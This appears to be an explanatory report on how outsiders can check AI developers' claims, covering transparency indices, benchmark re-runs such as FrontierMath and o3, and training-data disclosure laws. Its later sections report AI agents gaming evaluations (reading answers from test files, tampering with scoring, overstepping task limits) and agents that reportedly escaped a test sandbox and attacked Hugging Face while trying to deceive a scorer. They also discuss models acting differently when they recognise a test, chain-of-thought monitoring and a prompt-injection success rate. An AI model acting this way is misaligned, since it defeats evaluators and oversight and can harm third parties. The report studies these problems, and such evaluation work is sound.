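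Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) provides all 13 reports, so readers can check the scoring themselves. Someone who doubts one of IBM's points can look up the answer and judge whether it deserved the point. The reports are also a convenient source of claims to check, because each company answers 100 questions in one document, often more specifically than in its system card.

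### How consistent the scoring was

The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items (100 indicators for each of 13 companies), up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance, because most of the answers were no. The average score was about 31 before the companies' replies raised it by 9.71 points to 40.69. Two people who each said yes at random 31% of the time would both say yes on about 10% of the items (0.31 × 0.31) and both say no on about 48% (0.69 × 0.69), so they would agree on about 57%.

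The usual way to correct for this is to ask how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the scorers closed:

(0.894 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.75

Statisticians call this number Cohen's kappa, and by common rules of thumb 0.75 is substantial agreement. The true value is probably closer to 0.7, because the calculation treats all companies alike. Two people who knew only that IBM disclosed nearly everything and xAI almost nothing would already agree more than 57% of the time.

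The scorers mostly read the criteria the same way. But two people who read the same incomplete report will give the same wrong score, and their agreement can't reveal the error. The companies' replies are better evidence of such errors. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, the most of any company. A few changes came from the team making its scoring more uniform, but most came from the companies. Nearly a quarter of the average final score was added after the first round of scoring.

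Companies presumably gained some of those points by showing the team already public information that it had missed or misunderstood. They gained others by publishing information because the team had asked for it. A company that ignores the team's emails will therefore tend to score lower than an equally open one that answers them.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports Wan and colleagues wrote averaged 25. Companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive, so Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators where the evidence has to be public, such as whether the weights are available. Report writers averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others averaged 3.5, a proportionally much smaller gap than the one in the total scores. Six indicators are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a good part of the gap in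 total scores depends on who filled in the report, so a difference like the nine points between Google and DeepSeek may not mean much.

### Whether transparency fell

The headline score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two scores come from different tests. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. For 2025, the team wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept 9 unchanged. Many indicators became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few changes made points easier to get, including the one to the rule about information a company doesn't hold. Nobody knows how the companies would have scored in 2025 on the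 2024 test.

The set of companies also changed. The nine that appear in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, so most of the 17-point fall comes from companies leaving and joining. The five that left had averaged a little over 60 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Scores also moved very differently among the nine that stayed. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and Mistral by 37.

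The evidence that practice got worse is better where the wording of the indicators doesn't matter. Wan and colleagues give several examples of companies that stopped publishing something they had published in 2024:

- AI21 Labs had said that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens and had given figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. It gave none of these for its 2025 model.
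- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. It named nobody for o3.
- OpenAI had also explained how it detects people who break its usage policies and what it does about them. The o3 system card had much less on the subject.
- Meta had listed the kinds of behavior it restricted in Llama 2, in a technical report. It published no such list for Llama 4 and no technical report either.
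- Amazon had described how it would tell customers about new versions of its Titan models. It said that it did not publish a versioning protocol for its newer Nova models.

Two other examples are weaker. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its 2025 flagship was a closed model, which is a change in business strategy as much as in how openly it describes its work. Meta lost a point on hardware because it stopped reporting how many chips it used. It reported 16,000 Nvidia A100s in 2024, and 7.38 million hours of work on H100s, a newer chip, in 2025. The hours are more useful for estimating total computing power than a number of chips without their running time.

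Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report. In 2025, 30% did. The team contacted more companies the second time, some of which it had never scored, so the two groups aren't quite comparable. But two of the nine companies in both editions, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote a report in 2024 and not in 2025. (Anthropic still worked with the team at length on the report that the team wrote.)

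It seems that several leading companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, but that this alone lowered the industry's average by far less than 17 points.

### An AI agent as a second searcher

The 2025 edition took the team a year. To see whether software could do some of the searching, Wan and colleagues built an agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it look for evidence about the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches of the company's own sites and read any PDFs it found. People searched for the same information separately, and team members then compared the results.

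On average, the agent found something relevant that people had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and people found something the agent had missed on 8. The agent did at least as well as people for all six companies. About two-thirds of its extra finds were downstream, on subjects such as usage policies, where a company may scatter relevant information over many documents. People found more than the agent upstream. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream evidence usually sits deep inside a few long documents, which somebody has to read and understand.

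The agent also reported irrelevant material that looked relevant, which the people seldom did. Often only an expert could tell the difference. The team used the agent only to find evidence, and no AI system decided a published score. This also limits the harm from a conflict of interest, since the agent ran on a model made by one of the companies under review.

For someone checking a single developer, this suggests leaving the broad search to an agent and reading the system card and technical report personally. Claude 4 dates from May 2025, so a current agent would probably do better. The experiment also bears on the index itself, because if people missed relevant material on 13 indicators per company, a search by people alone is weak evidence that a company has not disclosed something.

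### Three other designs

Other indices are cheaper to produce, narrower, or broader. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses no human scorers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines one safety technique at three companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades how responsibly companies behave as well as what they disclose.

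| Index | Evidence | Who scores | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company reports, or a search by the team and an agent; company replies | Two researchers per item | 100 yes-or-no points |
| AI Transparency Atlas | Automated web search | Three language models, by majority vote | Weighted percentage |
| Chain-of-thought audit | System cards and published research | The authors | Full, partial or not reported, on five indicators |
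| AI Safety Index | Public material and a company survey | Seven outside experts | Letter grades in six domains |

#### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues wanted to score documents as an ordinary reader would find them, without help from the developer. Finding the right passage is hard because model cards have no standard layout. In the documents they studied, including 100 model cards from Hugging Face, information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

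The index's software takes each topic on a list, searches the web for what the developer has published about it, and passes the results to three language models. Each model labels the coverage as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. Safety evaluations carry 25% of the total weight, and critical risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, carry another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

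At that price anyone could repeat the exercise every week, which is a big advantage over an index that takes a year. The voting is the weak point because all three models judge the same search results. If the search misses a document, all three will label the topic absent. They may also all mistake long, specific-sounding text for substance. Mamirov and colleagues ran the software on many kinds of model, which shows that it can handle different documents. Checking whether its labels are right would require comparing them with labels from careful human readers.

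The Atlas put xAI among the highest-scoring developers, at around 80%, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index had it tied for last. Both results could be right. The Atlas reviewed documents for Grok 4.1, a newer model than Grok 3, and those documents concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in its scoring. The Index gives a third of its points to upstream information, about which xAI had disclosed very little.

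A developer could raise its Atlas score by writing a detailed paragraph under every heading. Because the weights are published, it could start with the sections worth the most. A section on child safety tests is worth up to four points, and one on energy use is worth one. If the tests were private, outsiders could read more about them but still couldn't run them.

#### The chain-of-thought audit

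Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. The technique works only while the text is readable and reflects what the model is really doing. Davies and Bearman argue that developers should report on five things:

- **Access:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and learn the relevant facts about the model's design
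- **Naturalness:** whether a person can follow the text
- **Faithfulness:** whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer
- **Detection:** how much harmful behavior gets past the monitor
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning and not only the model's actions

They chose these from 21 candidates, partly by how easily an outsider could verify each one. They then reviewed the latest system cards and the past year's research from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, up to mid-October 2026. All three companies received full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else.

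The audit can't be used to rank the three companies because their marks are identical. The notes on each indicator are more informative than the marks. A company may have received a partial mark because it tested only one kind of task, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave a summary without the data. Google DeepMind reported readability the way Davies and Bearman recommend, but still got the same mark as the other two.

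The audit also shows that a company can earn a full mark by disclosing a problem. OpenAI earned its full mark for uplift partly through the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models. An index of disclosure should reward a company for publishing bad news, so the mark doesn't mean that OpenAI's models had become easier to monitor.

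Davies and Bearman deliberately say what developers should report but not which tests they should use, because a developer might tune its models to do well on a fixed test. As a result, a developer can pick a test that suits it, and readers can't compare results across companies. Access matters more than the other four indicators here. A company could earn full marks on those four by publishing more of its own figures, but outsiders couldn't reproduce any of the results without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who have deeper access.

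#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026 and still had it on its home page in early December. The index has 37 indicators in six domains, and only one domain, information sharing, is mainly about disclosure. The others are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. Seven independent experts graded nine companies, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026).

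| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− |

Every company except Meta scored higher on information sharing than overall, so the overall grade is a poor guide to how much a company discloses. Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. It would probably have kept its old grade if one or two of the experts had given it a slightly higher mark.

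Expert judgment has an advantage over counting disclosures because experts can mark a company down for a policy that is detailed but bad. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development. A yes-or-no indicator for having a published safety policy would not have shown that. But readers have to trust the experts' judgment of what deserves a C, which is harder to check than a point given for naming a cloud provider.

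The experts also depend largely on what companies say about themselves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. A company could probably improve its grade by publishing a more thorough safety framework and answering the survey in full. Outsiders would then know more about what the company had promised, but they would need other evidence to check whether its staff kept those promises.

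## Re-running a developer's evaluations

An index can show that a developer published a score, but somebody has to run the test again to check that the score is right. For a public benchmark, this takes an account with the developer, a copy of the questions and enough money to pay for the model's answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, regularly runs new models through a set of benchmarks and publishes most of what another tester would need to repeat its work.

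### The procedure

1. Pin the model version. Record the exact identifier, the effort setting, the date and the company whose servers ran the model. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so a name may not be enough.
2. Copy the developer's protocol. Most published scores lack at least one required setting, so write down every guess.
3. Run enough samples to detect a gap of the size that would matter.
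4. Compute the uncertainty of both scores, the developer's as well as the new one.
5. Compare the scores, using a threshold chosen before the run.
6. If there is a gap, change one setting at a time to look for its cause. Until the checker has ruled out the ordinary causes, a gap is not good evidence that the developer inflated the score.

Epoch AI usually runs a model 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. It publishes its test code and, for several benchmarks, a log of every exchange with the model and how the software scored it, so readers can check Epoch's work.

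In one of its early re-runs, Epoch found a gap it couldn't fully explain. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) of 3 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Epoch attributed it to different settings but couldn't say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts or temperature.

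Checking a claim that a new model beats its rivals requires re-running the rivals too. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight had re-run the competing models under a single setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. A copied score may be accurate, but the difference between it and the new model's score could come from the setup.

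### How many runs are enough

Two kinds of random error affect a score. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and the benchmark's questions are only a sample of those its authors could have written. More runs reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

Suppose a model always gets 140 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 28. Its average score will be about 78%. A single run has a standard error of 3.0 points, and averaging 16 runs only lowers that to 2.7, because repeated runs don't add questions.

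The standard error of 2.7 points is the right one for judging how good the model is at science. But an outsider checking the developer's score uses the same 198 questions, so any luck in the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. In this example, the difference between one run by the developer and the average of 16 by the outsider has a standard error of only 1.4 points, so a three-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The outsider can estimate this smaller error from the repeated runs, provided the developer says how many times it ran the test.

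### Where gaps come from

On agentic tests, the scaffold usually matters most. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems in software projects. Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A tester can compare models by giving them all the same plain scaffold. To check a developer's headline score, the tester needs the scaffold the developer used, because a plain one may produce a lower score.

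The thinking budget is the maximum amount of text a model may produce while working on an answer. If the tester sets it too low, the model gets cut off before it finishes hard questions. Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, after models increasingly exceeded the old one, and re-ran several leading models, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some of the earlier scores may have been too low because of the old limit, so a checker should look for cut-off answers before trusting a low result.

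Prompts make less difference than they used to, at least on simple tests. Four common testing programs word GPQA Diamond's instructions differently and set default temperatures anywhere from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance because the test is so short. Formatting errors can lower older models' scores much more. Epoch AI's example is Yi-34B-Chat, which averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often didn't write its answer in the required form.

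Scores can also depend on how the tester connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. Scores for the same open model also differ between the companies that host it.

The grader is the rule, program or second AI model that decides which answers count. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) isolated the grader's effect by changing only how the agents' existing work was scored. Eight entries appeared on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two tests of how well AI can speed up software. The two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs of entries in opposite orders. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's reduced that number to six. The remaining six must have some other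 cause, such as the tasks.

Developers sometimes leave out questions. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A checker can calculate how far such an omission could shift a score. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 would be between 66.8%, if it failed all of the missing 23, and 71.4%, if it solved them all. An omission of this size can't explain a ten-point gap between the developer's score and the checker's.

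Mistakes in the test environment can produce much bigger gaps. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, outscored much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that its test environment contained the projects' complete history, including later fixes. The model had read the solutions, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

Finally, the developer may have tested a different model from the one it released. Outsiders can't correct for this difference by changing settings, because they don't have the model that produced the score.

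### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known dispute over a re-run involved several of these causes. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians and kept unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. The best model available then solved about 2%. In December OpenAI announced that o3, which it had not yet released, had solved more than 25%.

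OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on April 18 Epoch reported that it scored only about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, suggested that both the model and the test could have changed since December. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap of about 15 points, because the standard error of the difference would be less than four points even if each side had used only 200 problems.

#### The explanations

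During OpenAI's December announcement, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said that o3 got the score in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a lot of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* therefore treated 25% as a likely upper bound for a version with more computing power than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched what Epoch later found.

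GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) relays two more possible explanations from Epoch: OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, and Epoch had used a newer version of the problem set. The released o3 also differed from the prerelease model. OpenAI said the released version was "tuned for speed", according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025).

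These explanations are compatible. Outsiders could test some of them by giving the released model a bigger thinking budget or a better scaffold, but they couldn't run the prerelease model. The 25% may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but it was a poor guide to what customers would get. The comparison with rivals at 2% was also unfair if those models had used ordinary settings.

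#### Who owned the problems

OpenAI's role in creating the FrontierMath benchmark became public only around the time of the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and to nearly all the solutions. Many of the contributing mathematicians didn't know this. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors.

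OpenAI's access to the solutions made the score harder to interpret, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on them. Because an ordinary re-run can't detect memorized answers, Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had learned the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. The test could detect only a large difference, since a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points.

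Epoch kept the right to test any model on the problems and publish the results, and it did publish a score that embarrassed the company that had paid for the problems. The arrangement seems to have damaged the benchmark's credibility more than the independence of the April re-run.

#### Errors in the benchmark

Neither side knew in 2025 how many of the problems were faulty. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones across the four difficulty tiers.

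Epoch AI now puts the error rate in FrontierMath's first version at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest. When it uses old scores in its overall index of AI capabilities, it rescales them as though no model could have earned points on the faulty problems. The same adjustment would raise o3's 10% to roughly 18% and OpenAI's 25% to roughly 44%. Both sides used versions of the benchmark from before the corrections, so the errors don't explain the gap. But even a perfect reproduction can repeat a mistake in the answer key. The corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts.

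FrontierMath is now close to its ceiling. In June 2026 the top score on the corrected Tier 4 was about 88%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) reported. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

### Eight developers on one test

The o3 gap was unusually large. To see whether developers generally overstate their scores, Epoch AI took the best model from each of eight developers for which it had its own GPQA Diamond results and compared those results with the published scores. The last column below gives the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant in Epoch's test.

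| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
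| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. However, Mistral had not reported a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch used a score from another tester that the company had endorsed.

The test could easily have missed modest inflation. If OpenAI had overstated GPT-5's score by 4.3 points, the test would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant gap. The test also treats the developer's score as exact. If that score also has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the smallest significant gap rises from 4.3 to about 6.1 points.

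Epoch's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, which mostly cancels out when Epoch and a developer use the same questions. Epoch could detect smaller gaps between its scores and developers' scores by using only the variation between runs, but it would need to know how many runs each developer had averaged.

The eight gaps average +0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1 and a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +2.5. Without Mistral, the average is +1.1 and the interval is about −0.9 to +3.1. The data are therefore consistent with no average inflation on this test, or with a point or two, but not with five points.

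A re-run of GPQA Diamond is relatively likely to match the developer's score, because the benchmark is short, has fixed answers and needs no scaffold. But it is becoming less useful for catching exaggeration. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a top independent score of 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra. A developer whose model actually scores that high can overstate the result by at most 3.7 points.

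### A five-point difference

*Close, But How Close?*, a SPAR project from March 2026, checked how far developers' scores could be trusted in order to measure how far Chinese AI is behind American AI. SPAR pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors. The project found 194 cases, on 15 benchmarks, in which both the developer and an independent tester had scored the same model. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.51 to 6.55). There was no significant difference between US and Chinese developers.

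The disagreement with Epoch is unlikely to be due to chance, since the two intervals don't overlap. The projects probably measured different things. Setups can differ in more ways across fifteen benchmarks than on one multiple-choice test. The independent scores came mostly from Artificial Analysis, which runs models under standard conditions, while developers can choose the prompts, scaffolds and effort levels that suit their own models. If a developer tries several reasonable setups and publishes the best result, its model will also tend to score lower when someone else runs the test, even if the published number is accurate.

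Errors in matching may have added to the gap. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases. The software then checked whether the two testers had used the same model, benchmark and method. Where the records didn't describe the method, the language model judged whether the two results were comparable. Testers rarely record their settings, so it must often have had little information to use. Mistakes could easily make developers seem to exaggerate, because they like to publish the score from their best configuration, and the software might pair it with an outsider's run at a lower effort level.

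The project's stated weaknesses include the small number of benchmarks with enough data, its reliance on a single model (Gemini 3 Flash) to verify matches, and a bias toward models that both developers and outsiders had tested. It can't detect whether a developer trained a model on a benchmark's questions. An audit of its methods found 27 problems. The most serious included a bias toward reasoning models when choosing between versions, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers.

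In the page's example of a matched pair, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 83.7% on GPQA Diamond according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the overall average, but that average is 25 times as large, or about 5 points. The 0.2-point gap is much closer to what Epoch found on the same benchmark.

Five points is a reasonable first guess at how far a developer's score might fall when someone else runs the test under standard settings, but it is weak evidence of how much developers exaggerate. Repeating the comparison with cleaner data could give a better estimate. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collects 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks, records where each score came from, and identifies 13 of the benchmarks that Artificial Analysis also measures. The paper uses the data to study how to combine scores into rankings,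 so the question of inflation is still open.

### Testing the same claim another way

Outsiders can't re-run the private workplace test behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra takes fewer improper actions, but they can try to replicate the result by writing their own test of similar behavior.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of this kind. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, as Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes. These are some of the results for the 20 models tested:

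| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The low rates for OpenAI's new models are consistent with the company's claim but don't confirm it. Gray Swan's scenarios only partly overlap with OpenAI's, and OpenAI claimed an improvement over GPT-6 Astra, not over other companies' models. The uncertainty is also large for models near the top. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the first few models means little, though the difference between 4.1% and 50.9% is large enough to take seriously.

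Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results because the companies it ranks are potential customers. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers private testing before release, with findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. It has still published a bad result for Nvidia. In its test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

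One published bad result doesn't rule out bias elsewhere, and outsiders can't repeat the tests exactly because Gray Swan keeps the tasks private. It has a good reason, which is to keep them out of training data, but the tracker's scores then have the same weakness as the developers' scores. The best check on the tracker's scores would be a similar test by somebody who doesn't sell to AI companies.

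### When the model works against the test

A model can pass a task by cheating, without having the ability the task was meant to measure. Re-running the evaluation won't necessarily reveal this, because if both testers leave the same shortcut open, the model may take it both times and their scores will agree.

Models cheat on evaluations often enough to affect published results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text by attacking simulated systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute examined tried to get around the rules.

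*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raised models' scores. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited the records of all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, which fell to 26.1% after the auditors removed passes that involved cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions, and others had read the answers from the testing system's files. Each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single models.

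Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more. Kouremetis cites earlier audits that found far less cheating, including one by the US standards agency NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs from the same family of tasks. How much cheating a checker finds evidently depends on the models, the tasks and how closely somebody reads the logs.

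Closing the shortcut and testing again measures its effect more directly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) did this, or found an equivalent comparison, for five known flaws in benchmarks. The flaws had raised scores by between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, an empty submission could earn full marks. These cases were chosen because something had gone wrong, so they show how bad the problem can get rather than its usual size.

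Someone re-running an agentic test should read a sample of the successful runs, count those that passed by cheating, and report the score with and without them. The test should also be securely isolated from the internet. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

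If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, replications are weaker evidence, as are reproductions, because a new test such as Gray Swan's may be as recognizable as the developer's. Testers can make tasks more realistic, or vary the clues that reveal a test and see whether the model's behavior changes. They can also search the model's written reasoning for mentions of a test, but the developers of most leading closed models don't show customers the raw reasoning.

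## Testing statements about training data and computing power

Outsiders can't repeat a company's training the way they can rerun a public benchmark, because they lack the company's data and computers. They need other ways to test statements about these inputs, and they have few statements to test because companies disclose very little about either. An EU law and a California law now require developers to publish at least a summary of their training data.

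### What the law requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model, and gives the amount of each type of content, such as text or images, as one of three very broad ranges. The second lists the sources. The third describes how the provider processed the content, including what it did to comply with copyright law and remove illegal material.

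How much the provider must reveal depends on the source:

- **Large public datasets:** their names
- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies
- **Licensed and other private data:** a limited description, with names only for some datasets that the public already knows about
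- **User data:** minimal information
- **Synthetic data:** the names of the AI models that produced it, if those models are on the market

The provider doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources or list individual works. A newspaper that finds its domain in the summary learns that the provider scraped it, but the owner of a small blog learns almost nothing from its absence, because even a scraped blog would probably be among the 90% of domains left out. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but providers can refuse.

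The EU's AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office will not check whether particular works were in the data.

The duty to publish a summary of training content took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, a year before the AI Office was due to start enforcing it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026, and found five, none from a major provider. Companies had little to lose by waiting until enforcement began, so this count mainly reflects the law's first months and is weaker evidence of how well it works.

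California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a developer to cover twelve topics about its training data on its website. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists the topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and when the developer collected them. Several topics need only a yes or no, such as whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts a few kinds of systems, such as those built for national security and available only to a federal agency.

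*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first disclosures. OpenAI posted a short document naming broad sources, such as public data, data from partners and information from users. Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and said that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. A claim worded that way can hardly be false, so a checker can't test it. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues judged none of the three disclosures specific enough to guarantee protection of personal data or copyright.

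xAI sued to block the law. It told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It also argued that the law was too vague and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that xAI had not shown, in his view, that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'.

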